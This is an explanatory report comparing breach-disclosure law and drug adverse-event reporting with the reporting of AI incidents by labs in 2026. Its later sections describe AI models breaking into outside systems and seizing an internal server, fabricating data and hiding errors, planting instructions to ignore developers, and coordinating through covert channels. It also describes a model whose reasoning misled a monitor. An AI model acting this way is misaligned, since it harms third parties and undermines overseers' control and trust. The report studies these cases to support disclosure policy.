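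Delay also seemed to matter when someone else broke the news. Share prices fell by an average of 4.83% over 30 trading days if the company had known about the attack for more than two weeks, compared with 1.30% if it had known for less. But when companies themselves disclosed an attack after at least two weeks, their shares did no worse than those of companies that disclosed sooner. If this holds for AI labs, a lab that has delayed disclosing an incident can still do better by announcing it than by waiting for someone else to reveal it.

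A further test casts doubt on whether investors punish withholding itself. Companies with worse attacks were more likely to withhold them, so the researchers used differences in state law to separate the effect of withholding from that of severity. After this correction, withholding by itself no longer lowered share prices. Investors may therefore react mainly to how bad the attack was, in which case a company caught hiding an attack loses little more than if it had disclosed it.

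Lawsuits may not discourage concealment much either. According to Amir and colleagues, a lawsuit follows almost every breach that becomes public, whether or not the company disclosed it. A company that succeeds in hiding an attack avoids the lawsuit.

### What notification laws changed

By the end of 2009, 45 US states had laws requiring companies to notify people whose personal information had been lost or stolen. If such laws work, companies under stricter ones should hide fewer attacks. Amir and colleagues identified 25 states and Puerto Rico that also required companies to notify the attorney general of certain breaches. Companies incorporated there withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% for those incorporated elsewhere.

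The difference is in the expected direction, but it rests on about six withheld attacks in the stricter states. The place of incorporation is also only a rough guide to which law applies. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) explains that the duty to notify depends on where the affected customers live, so a company incorporated in a lenient state still has to notify its Californian customers under California's law.

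Clear reporting duties may also deter managers from profiting from a secret. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading in companies that were withholding news of an attack. Managers were less likely to trade this way where state law clearly required them to report attacks than where reporting was left to their discretion.

#### The effect on identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues asked whether breach notification laws reduced the harm that breaches cause. The laws could do so by prompting people who receive a notice to protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports, and by encouraging companies to invest in better security so that they don't have to send notices.

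The number of reported breaches can't show whether this happened, because it rises once a law requires companies to report them, even if the actual number is falling. The researchers therefore looked at identity theft, using complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted a law with changes in states that had not. They also controlled for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country.

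Romanosky and colleagues estimate that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 5.7%. That is less than 2% of all identity theft, even if breaches cause 30% of it, the upper end of the range in their manuscript.

The estimate also changed as the researchers improved their data. An early draft found no statistically significant effect, which a trade publication took as proof that the laws did not work. *Please read more carefully*, a post on Adam Shostack's blog, objected that the data might not have been good enough to show an effect. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that a later version, covering 2002 to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%. The effect is probably real but small, and the estimate changed too much between drafts for the exact number to be reliable.

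Victims' complaints are also an imperfect measure of identity theft, because many victims never complain and most don't know how the thief got their details. The laws may have made victims more likely to notice and report a theft, which would hide part of the laws' benefit.

Critics doubted that notices were worth sending. Romanosky and colleagues quote the law professor Fred Cate's argument that if breaches cause real harm, a notice is too little, and if they don't, it is an unnecessary expense. People who get too many notices may also stop reading them. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024) still calls the effectiveness of notification laws "far from settled".

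Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work* notes that the laws differ in whether companies must also tell regulators, who can enforce them, and how likely harm must be before a company has to send a notice. At least 25 states required a notice whenever an unauthorised person had probably acquired the data. Others required one only if the company thought harm was likely, which gives companies that want to stay silent an excuse. Maximum penalties ranged from $10,000 in Arizona to $500,000 in Florida. Because of these differences, an average across all the laws may hide some that work well and others that do nothing.

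Evidence from other fields suggests that compulsory disclosure can change behaviour when the information is easy to compare. Romanosky and colleagues describe a US programme that made factories report their toxic emissions each year. The companies whose share prices fell most after the first reports later cut their emissions the most. In another study, restaurants improved their hygiene once they had to display their inspection grades.

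### The SEC's four-day rule

State laws protect people whose data is stolen, while the SEC's rule protects investors and also covers attacks that involve no personal data. The SEC (2023) adopted the rule after issuing guidance, starting in 2011, on how existing disclosure duties applied to cybersecurity. US public companies must now disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They do so under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the notice they file when something important happens between their regular reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, the notice must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its actual or likely impact on the company.

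The four business days start when the company decides that the breach is material, which may be long after the attack. The SEC expects companies to make this decision promptly, but a company that is slow to decide gets more time. If it doesn't yet know the impact, it can file without that information and add it within four business days of finding out, so a first notice filed on time may contain very little.

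Companies filed fewer of these notices than one might expect. Between December 2023, when the rule took effect, and early 2025, 54 companies made 80 filings about cybersecurity incidents, only 26 of them under Item 1.05, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*.

Many companies instead used Item 8.01, a general heading for events companies choose to report. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, companies increasingly use this item for incidents they do not consider material, following guidance from the SEC. The separation is useful to investors because a notice under Item 1.05 would no longer show that an incident was serious if companies filed every incident there as a precaution.

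Voluntary filings may have increased because companies became more open once there was an accepted place to report minor incidents. Or companies may have used Item 8.01 to report serious incidents without calling them material. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't show how much damage the incidents eventually caused.

#### How much the filings tell investors

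Share prices should move after a filing only if investors learn something from it. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, found that when companies disclosed their first hack, their share prices fell and trading rose as investors sold. Investors therefore did learn something from the announcements, although the effect on prices was short-lived. The hacks affected companies' policies for up to five years.

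This does not show that the SEC's rule made announcements more informative, because Tosun studied hacks in general. A small price movement is also hard to interpret, since the filing may have been too vague to be useful, investors may already have known about the hack, or the hack may have done little damage. A better test would compare each first notice with the damage the company later reported, and check whether notices under Item 1.05 preceded larger losses than those under Item 8.01.

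#### The campaign to repeal it

Both of the SEC's Republican commissioners objected to the rule when the agency adopted it in July 2023, and Republican appointees have since gained a majority under a new chair, Paul Atkins, LexBlog reports. Banking associations asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 in a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* in 2025. That November, the SEC dropped its lawsuit against the software company SolarWinds and its head of security over their cybersecurity disclosures, according to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update*.

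Item 1.05 was still in place in April 2026, when five financial trade associations again urged the SEC to repeal it. Failing that, they asked the agency to narrow the rule and add a safe harbour for statements about the future (Gharia (2026), in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). The SEC has been loosening other reporting duties, and in May 2026 it proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of every quarter (Cahill, *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*). A duty to disclose incidents could therefore be weakened within a few years of its adoption, before researchers have established whether it works.

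### Sharing with rivals

Companies can also warn each other about attacks without telling the public. Chris Butera, a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), described the benefit as "one organization's detection is another's protection". In 1998 a US presidential directive encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, where members exchange warnings about attacks and weaknesses.

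The problem is that members can take warnings without contributing any. Suppose an undetected flaw would cost each of two companies 10, and a search that is certain to find it costs 6. If they work separately, each company searches and they spend 12 in total. If they share findings, one search protects both and they save 6. But each would rather the other did the search, and if both wait, each loses 10.

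In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed what happens when companies share information about cybersecurity. In their model, sharing lets each company reach the same level of security for less money, so companies spend less on it, and overall security can rise or fall. Without some incentive to share, each company tries to free-ride on the others' spending and withholds its own information, so they all invest too little.

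Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2005. They modelled companies that compete on price and choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share. In their model, doing more of either gives a company reason to do more of the other. Sharing is more valuable when the companies' products are close substitutes, and larger companies gain more from it.

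The models therefore differ on whether sharing weakens a company's own efforts. Gal-Or and Ghose's result is encouraging for AI labs, which are large and sell similar products. But the labs' experience in July 2026 looks more like the situation that worried Gordon and colleagues. The other three labs did not plan to free-ride, but they benefited from Anthropic's search without contributing to it.

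Legal risk is another obstacle, because a warning to a rival can become evidence in a lawsuit. A 2015 US law protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. In November 2026, three dozen business groups were pressing Congress to renew it (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). They want it to last until 2035, but a stopgap measure keeps it in place only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

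The campaign shows that industries such as banking and electricity value the protection. It is much weaker evidence that companies share information, because a company can belong to a sharing centre and lobby for it while contributing almost nothing. A useful measure would be how many members submit original warnings, and how quickly.

Private sharing also does little to help customers judge a company. It can give the company less reason to make a public announcement, as it did for Google, because the labs that need the warning already have it.

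### A federal rule still waiting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health care to report major incidents to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They will have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report any ransom payment.

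The duty takes effect only once CISA issues a final rule, which it had not done by November 2026. CISA proposed a version in April 2024, received many requests to narrow it, and missed a legal deadline in October 2025. A lapse in government funding then delayed further public meetings until June 2026. In July, the agency expected to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November.

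In the meantime, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though other organisations can do so voluntarily and ask CISA to keep their information confidential. On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed form for describing attacks in a standard vocabulary, which it hopes will help it recognise when seemingly separate incidents are part of one campaign. The same approach might have linked the four labs' incidents sooner in summer 2026.

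CIRCIA set its basic reporting deadlines in 2022, and most of the argument since then has been about which organisations and incidents it should cover. An AI law that sets a 72-hour deadline but leaves those questions for later may likewise produce no compulsory reports for years.

### When the company's own system is the attacker

In an ordinary breach, the company that must decide whether to disclose it is also a victim. In most of the AI incidents of 2026, the lab's own model broke into someone else's systems. This changes who has the evidence, who has a legal duty to report, and how an admission affects the company's reputation.

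When a lab's model breaks into another company, the legal duty to disclose falls mostly on the victim, even though the lab may be the only one that knows about the attack. State notification laws apply to the business that holds the stolen data, and the SEC's rule defines an incident by the danger to a company's own systems and information. The victim may therefore have to notify its customers or investors, while the lab has no similar duty under these rules. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact in July had noticed the attack, so in practice any duty they had to notify customers depended on Anthropic telling them first.

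Item 1.05 could still apply to a listed lab whose model attacked the lab's own systems. For example, OpenAI's agents took over one of its internal servers, and a public company would have had to consider whether that was material. Such an incident probably wouldn't be material for most labs, given how large they or their parent companies are.

Data breaches and AI incidents are also detected differently. A company that has lost customers' data often has the only detailed evidence of how it happened, but when a model attacks an outside organisation, both sides have logs. The victim can publish its own account, as Hugging Face did, which makes a false report riskier for the lab. But the victim may not know whose model it was, and the people who dealt with the attack on RubyGems went four months without knowing. Human hackers sometimes reveal a breach by boasting or by publishing what they stole.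 LinkedIn acknowledged one of its breaches after hackers had posted its users' passwords online and asked for help cracking them. A lab's model is less likely to expose the lab in this way, although OpenAI's agents did leave thousands of public messages.

Labs should also be more reluctant to disclose than hacked companies, because a lab has to admit that its own product did the damage, while a hacked company can present itself as the target of a crime and customers may sympathise. But a break-in by an AI can make the lab's product look more powerful, which being hacked never does for a company's products. These two differences push in opposite directions, so evidence from breaches is a poor guide to how often labs will disclose.

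The reasons for delay also differ. A hacked company may need a few days to fix the vulnerability before disclosing the breach, so that other attackers don't exploit it. A lab can usually stop its own model at once. It may still have to wait for the victim to make repairs, but that is a better reason to withhold the victim's name and the technical details than to say nothing at all.

Customers can also do less with news of an AI incident than with news of a data breach. Notification laws were supposed to reduce identity theft partly by letting people protect themselves, for example by cancelling a stolen card. A business that uses a lab's model can restrict the model's access to its systems or switch to another supplier, but a report about one test may not tell it whether it needs to do either. The laws were also supposed to make companies more careful, because they would fear having to admit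 a failure. This effect carries over to AI labs more easily, but only if labs expect that they will have to disclose incidents. They have much less to fear if they can decide for themselves which incidents are serious enough to report.

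## Evidence from adverse-event reporting in medicine

Drug companies have less freedom than AI labs to decide which harms are serious enough to report, because the law defines "serious". Regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom have collected reports of suspected side effects since the 1960s. The reports have revealed dangers that clinical trials missed, but most side effects go unreported, and comparing drugs by the number of reports is misleading.

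### How the system works

eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* defines an event as serious under the American rule if it kills a patient, threatens their life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Other important events can also count as serious, based on medical judgement. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it. A manufacturer must report any event that is both serious and unexpected to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days of first learning of it. It reports the rest periodically, every quarter for the first three years after approval and then every year.

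The manufacturer must report such events whether or not it believes the drug was to blame, and it may deny that a report is an admission of fault. It must also review information from any source, including foreign sales and medical journals. If it fails to keep records and make reports, the FDA can withdraw approval of the drug.

Doctors and patients mostly report adverse events by choice, either to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must pass the information on. The FDA pools the reports in a database called FAERS. According to *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* (De, 2018), 95% of reports reach the FDA through manufacturers. In March 2026 the FDA launched a platform that publishes new reports in real time instead of quarterly (FDA, 2026). On its first day the platform held 32.8 million reports, 2.9 million of them involving a death, according to *Early Evaluation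 of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026).

The British equivalent is the Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Companies have a legal duty to report serious reactions, while reporting is voluntary for health professionals and patients. MHRA tells the public they can report a reaction without being certain what caused it. The scheme receives about 60,000 reports in an average year, according to *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*, by the agency's chief safety officer, Cave. The scheme already accepts reports about medical devices that consist of software or AI.

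According to FDA, individual adverse-event reports are the most common source of the information that companies use to update the safety section of a drug's label after approval.

### Reactions that nobody reports

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second, more thorough count of the same events. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions were missing from the official system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

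If 94% of adverse reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. The figure is about 6 if 82% go unreported, and 50 if 98% do. A regulator who knows only the number of reports therefore can't estimate the number of reactions with any precision.

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious reactions more reliably than others. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for the more serious reactions was still 95%. In nineteen studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

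Later estimates vary even more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin dies and peels away. Only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national monitoring programme. At a single Australian centre, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs.

*Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (Alatawi and Hansen, 2017) compared the reports in FAERS, the American reporting system, with the number of events expected from each drug's use and known side effects. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share of expected events that was reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the event. For some other drugs it exceeded 100%, so either the expected number was too low or the reports included duplicates and events that the drug hadn't caused.

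Most of this under-reporting probably involves no concealment. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) notes that an earlier review had strongly linked under-reporting to what health professionals know and believe about reporting. A doctor who doesn't file a report often has little to hide and may just be busy or unsure of the cause. AI labs can miss or neglect incidents for equally innocent reasons, but they also have a motive to keep quiet.

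### Companies that report late

Manufacturers have a legal deadline, so researchers can check whether they meet it. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined reports that companies had sent to the FDA. It covered 1.6 million reports from 2004 to 2014, according to BioPharma Dive. Companies sent 160,383 of them, or about 10%, after the 15-day deadline, and 40,500 of the late reports involved deaths. Reports of patient deaths were more likely to be late than other reports.

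Karaca-Mandic told the Minnesota Daily that deaths may be reported late because they take longer to investigate or because companies deliberately hold back the worst news. A researcher at Tufts University objected that speed should not take priority over accuracy, but the American rule largely addresses this by letting a company file what it knows within 15 days and add the results of its investigation in a follow-up report. A slow investigation is therefore a weak excuse for a late first report, though a company may need time to establish that an event falls under the rule.

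The study can also be read more favourably, since companies met the deadline about 90% of the time, but it covers only events they eventually reported. Karaca-Mandic told Becker's Hospital Review that the findings probably understate the problem, because a company could classify a serious event as non-serious and never send an urgent report. AI labs could do the same under any law that set a deadline only for serious incidents.

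The penalty may also be too severe to use. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills urged the FDA to start withdrawing approval from the worst offenders. But withdrawing approval would take a drug away from patients who benefit from it, so a company has reason to doubt that the FDA would do so over late reports.

#### Vioxx and other cases of selective disclosure

Some companies have withheld much more than a single report. The best-known case is rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* lists it among four drugs over which three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions.

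The same article describes two cases in which a company had relevant research that others did not see. The maker of aprotinin failed to disclose its own safety database at a meeting of FDA advisers about the drug. In 2010, lawyers discovered that a manufacturer's 1993 report had identified fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, in mice given gadodiamide, a drug that makes scans clearer. A company could therefore submit every patient report on time and still withhold the study that would explain them.

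Companies can also disguise the nature of the reactions they report. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of this and discusses the slimming drug dexfenfluramine as an example. Similarly, an AI lab could report "unexpected network activity" when its model had broken into a company's systems, and a reporting deadline alone would not prevent this.

### Why the counts mislead

Humira, a drug for arthritis and other immune diseases, has more reports in FAERS than any other product, 662,612 by Lakhan's count. Drugs that are widely used or have been on the market for many years collect more reports, so a high count doesn't show that a drug is more dangerous. If one drug has 1,000 reports from 10 million patients and another has 100 reports from 100,000 patients, the first has ten times as many reports but a tenth of the rate. FAERS has no reliable figures for how many people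 took each drug, so nobody can calculate such rates from it, and the FDA warns against using its data to compare drugs.

Duplicate reports inflate the counts further, for example when a patient and the manufacturer report the same event. Counts of the 2026 AI incidents have the same problem. AISI and OpenAI each described the two actions that GPT-5.6 Sol took during AISI's test, so anyone who added up the published accounts would count each action twice.

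Changes in the law also affect how many reports are filed. After new legislation came into force in 2012, much of the growth in the EU's database came from the public reporting non-serious reactions, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*. Likewise, a rise in reported AI incidents after New York's RAISE Act takes effect would be poor evidence that models had become more dangerous.

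#### Reports that follow publicity

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, without a rise in the events reported. This happened in New Zealand after the country moved about 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in 2017. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted the reports of adverse reactions each month. There were 6 a month before the media coverage, about 26 while newspaper stories were appearing, and 79 during later television news coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items had mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24. After the coverage ended, the total returned to about its original level.

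MacKrill and colleagues interpret this as a nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. If so, some patients really did have more symptoms, and stimulated reporting doesn't explain the whole rise. The number of reports can't show how many people felt worse and how many only became more willing to report.

Official warnings have a less consistent effect. *Stimulated reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared real FDA alerts with sham ones for 100 drugs. Reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, so the alerts made no general difference, though a few drugs showed large increases. Most of the team worked for AdverseEvents, Inc. *US Food and Drug Administration Safety Advisories* examined 16 later FDA warnings and also found no consistent pattern, with large increases in a few cases. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis,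 a breakdown of muscle, more than doubled after publicity in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*.

Publicity can also speed up reporting. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* found that the median delay in reporting a reaction to the antibiotic telithromycin fell from about 11 months to 16 days after an FDA advisory.

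Something similar happened with AI in summer 2026. Most of the incidents that labs disclosed after OpenAI's admission had taken place between January and May. The burst of disclosures reflects when labs were looking for incidents and reporting them, and is weak evidence of when their models misbehaved most.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Without patient numbers, regulators can still ask whether one kind of event takes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. The proportional reporting ratio compares that share with the share for all other drugs. Suppose the event is liver injury:

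| | Liver injury | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug being studied | a = 20 | b = 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

The ratio is (a/(a+b)) / (c/(c+d)), which here is (20/500) / (100/10,000) = 0.04/0.01 = 4. Liver injury is four times as common among reports for this drug as among reports for the other drugs.

The calculation avoids some problems of raw counts. If twice as many people take the drug, a and b both double and the ratio stays the same. Under-reporting by doctors also cancels out, as long as it affects every kind of event equally.

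But the drug could have a ratio of 4 without being any more likely than other drugs to injure the liver. Suppose this drug and the others all injure the livers of 1 patient in 10,000. For every 10,000 patients, the others also cause 99 other adverse events, while this drug causes only 24. If all events are equally likely to be reported, liver injury makes up 1 in 25 of this drug's reports and 1 in 100 of the others'. The ratio is 4 because this drug causes fewer other events.

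Publicity also distorts the ratio, because it increases reports of one event more than reports of others. If a news story led to 20 extra reports of liver injury, the drug would have 40 such reports out of 520, and the ratio would rise to 7.7.

An event reported after someone takes a drug may also be a coincidence. Some analysts treat three reports of the same event as enough to investigate, but *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* points out that this threshold was meant for events that are very rare in the general population. The background risks it cites imply about 0.01 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis among 10,000 people, compared with 110 cases of problem gambling. Three reports of problem gambling could therefore easily have nothing to do with the drug, while three of toxic epidermal necrolysis would be alarming. A high ratio is a reason to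 run a proper study, in which researchers know how many people took the drug and can compare them with similar people who did not.

### Two AI counts that cannot be ranked

In July 2026 Anthropic reported incidents in 6 of 141,006 test runs. Days later AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Simple division gives 0.004% and 15.6%, so the second figure is about 3,700 times the first.

Part of that gap arises because Anthropic counted runs and AISI counted actions. AISI's 19 actions took place in 10 runs, or 8.2% of its total, so comparing runs with runs narrows the gap to a factor of about 1,900. The remaining gap doesn't show which organisation was more careful, because AISI's agents had internet access by design and all faced the same difficult challenge, while Anthropic's total covered many different exercises. A model that finds the hidden information quickly has little need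 to leave the practice network, so many of Anthropic's runs may have offered no opportunity for an incident.

Even a "run" is not a standard unit, because runs vary in length. Those in Anthropic's incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to the company's later account. Medical researchers handle a similar problem by counting patient-years instead of patients, and labs could count the hours a model spent with a live connection.

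AISI's runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so counting them as 19 separate failures would be like counting each symptom of one patient's reaction as a separate patient.

A lab can change its incident rate by choosing a different denominator. Anthropic's September search found 7 affected runs in about 481 million transcripts, or 1 in 69 million, compared with 1 in 23,500 in July. The rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 even though the company had found an additional incident, because many of the added transcripts came from tests unrelated to hacking.

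Comparisons within a single test are more useful. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time. They weren't fully independent, so the evidence is weaker than that.

Unlike doctors, labs can also put different models through the same incident. Anthropic built a replica of a misconfigured hacking exercise and found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautioned that uncertainty about the set-up makes the results hard to interpret, but they are a much better basis for comparing the models than the number of incidents each has caused.

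### What a common report would add

Drug companies fill in the same fields for every case, and the FDA codes events with a shared medical dictionary. Several of these fields would have answered questions that the accounts of 2026 left open.

| Drug report | AI equivalent | What it would have helped to settle |
|---|---|---|
| dates of the reaction and of the company's receiving the report | dates of the incident, its detection and the first report | how long each lab took to find and disclose an incident |
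| dose and dates of treatment | model version, safeguards, internet access and hours run | how AISI's runs differed from Anthropic's |
| whether the reaction stopped without the drug and returned with it | whether the behaviour recurs when the lab replays the run | whether Gemini would usually stop after hitting a real company |
| who first reported the reaction | who first noticed the incident | whether an outsider forced the lab to speak |
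| one case number for the first report and all follow-ups | one number for every account of the incident | whether two labs' models attacked the same business |

An AI incident report form could also include the number of comparable runs. Drug regulators lack the equivalent figure because nobody records every dose that patients take, but an AI lab can log every run.

Follow-up reports would ease the conflict between speed and accuracy. China requires a preliminary notice within 24 hours of a death that a drug may have caused and a complete report within 15 days, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*. If Anthropic's July post had been the first stage of such a process, readers would have known to wait for a fuller analysis before accepting its conclusion.

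A common severity scale would give each lab less discretion over which incidents deserve attention. Under a system like the FDA's, Google would have had to report its break-ins even if they did no harm, because low-severity events must still be reported, but in the periodic report instead of the urgent one.

The medical definition of "unexpected" would also be useful for AI incidents. An adverse event is unexpected if it is more severe than the label describes, so the death of liver tissue is unexpected when the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. Anthropic described its incidents as more severe cases of behaviour it had already reported in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. If system cards were treated like drug labels, those incidents would have counted as unexpected and needed an urgent report.

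The medical definition of "serious" would need more changes. An event counts as life-threatening only if the patient was at immediate risk of death from the event as it happened. Many AI incidents matter because of the harm they could have caused, so an AI scale would have to rate potential harm separately from actual harm.

A neutral recipient, such as a regulator, could combine reports that reveal little separately. In May 2026 RubyGems, the German wiki and Wikimedia's sites all had unusual activity that people later linked to OpenAI's agents. The Yellow Card scheme encourages people to report even when they are unsure of the cause. If all three had done so to one office, someone might have noticed the connection months earlier. The recipient could also remove duplicates and take reports from a lab's own staff, much as the FDA plans to handle whistleblower submissions on its new platform.

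### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

There are too few AI labs and incidents for these statistics to work well. In the liver example, removing one report lowers the ratio only from 4 to 3.8. Suppose instead that 3 of a lab's 12 reports involve hacking, compared with 4 of 40 for all other labs. The ratio is 2.5, but with one fewer hacking report from the lab it would be 1.8. A lab that searched thoroughly for incidents could also file most of the industry's reports, and its rivals' ratios would then depend mainly on that lab's reporting habits. For now, investigators would learn more from reading each report closely than from calculating ratios.

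AI models also change so fast that few people may still be using one by the time enough reports about it have accumulated. Decades-old reports about aspirin still apply because the substance hasn't changed, whereas Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, and by September the company was already testing two newer ones. A regulator could instead group reports by situation, such as hacking tests with an open internet connection, because the same mistake can recur with a new model.

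The largest difference is who sees the event. Manufacturers forward most drug reports, but a patient or doctor has usually noticed the reaction first and can tell the regulator directly. An AI incident may appear only in the lab's own logs, where even the lab may overlook it. Anthropic tested one kind of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried the company most. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. The company's newer live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

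This is also why nobody can give an under-reporting rate for AI labs comparable to Hazell and Shakir's 94%. An outside team would need to search intensively for incidents in a random sample of a lab's logs, then check how many the lab had already reported. If the team found 10 incidents and the lab had reported 2 of them, the under-reporting rate in that sample would be 80%. Medical researchers could find unreported reactions by examining patients and hospital records, but researchers studying AI incidents would first need the lab's permission to look.

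## Rules that would make disclosures credible

A law could give researchers that access without the lab's permission. It could also specify when a lab must disclose an incident, what the account must contain, and what penalties the lab faces for hiding or slanting the facts. It is difficult to make labs better off reporting honestly than staying silent without also weakening their incentive to be careful.

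### Deadlines

OpenAI promised a disclosure framework when it confirmed that its agents had used the German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI published the framework on 16 September 2026. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (2026), any employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI will publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations will take longer. Employees who want a case disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them.

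OpenAI released six cases at the same time:

- An unreleased model of the Astra family slipped instructions into its summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes, invented missing historical data and concealed mismatches between versions of its sources.
- A model searched the code-hosting site GitHub for exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still couldn't get the earnings data it wanted, it made the data up.
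- In October and again in January, models uploaded users' material to public file-hosting services without asking.
- Models used an internal software server as a message board, swapping requests and answers between separate training samples.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services for other agents to fetch, despite instructions to use only local files.

OpenAI had already described the message board at Black Hat in August. As far as is known, no victim or journalist was about to reveal the other five, so OpenAI was freer to keep quiet about them than about most of its earlier incidents.

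Without a deadline, a lab can always justify another week of investigation, and outsiders can't tell thoroughness from stalling. A published deadline at least makes lateness visible. Anthropic published its first three incidents four business days after learning of them, AISI took five, and OpenAI took four for Irregular's test. Google took about 34, and OpenAI took 23 to describe its agents' takeover of its own server. A six-day deadline would have required those last two disclosures weeks sooner without affecting the others.

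However, OpenAI expects to use its slowest track mainly for complex cases that involve third parties. Every break-in of the summer involved a third party, so the incidents that matter most to outsiders have the weakest deadline. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

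#### When the clock starts

Fried and Sabin do not say when OpenAI starts counting the six business days. If the count started with the monitoring alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If it started on 20 July, when OpenAI realised that the intruder was its own, the deadline would have been 28 July. If it starts only when reviewers assign a case to a track, an unassigned case has no deadline.

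The six cases also suggest that incidents can take a long time to detect. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest event to October. Both accounts can be right if nobody noticed the October upload until mid-March or later.

American stockbrokers face a stricter deadline. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded self-regulator, requires firms to report certain events within 30 calendar days of when they knew, or *should have known*, about them. Applied to AI, this wording would remove some of the advantage of not looking for incidents. Labs could object that "should have known" invites judgment in hindsight, because an alert that looks obvious in August may have been one of hundreds in June. A narrower rule could count the days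 from the first alert or staff report that a later investigation traces to the incident, and excuse a lab that can show it followed up properly.

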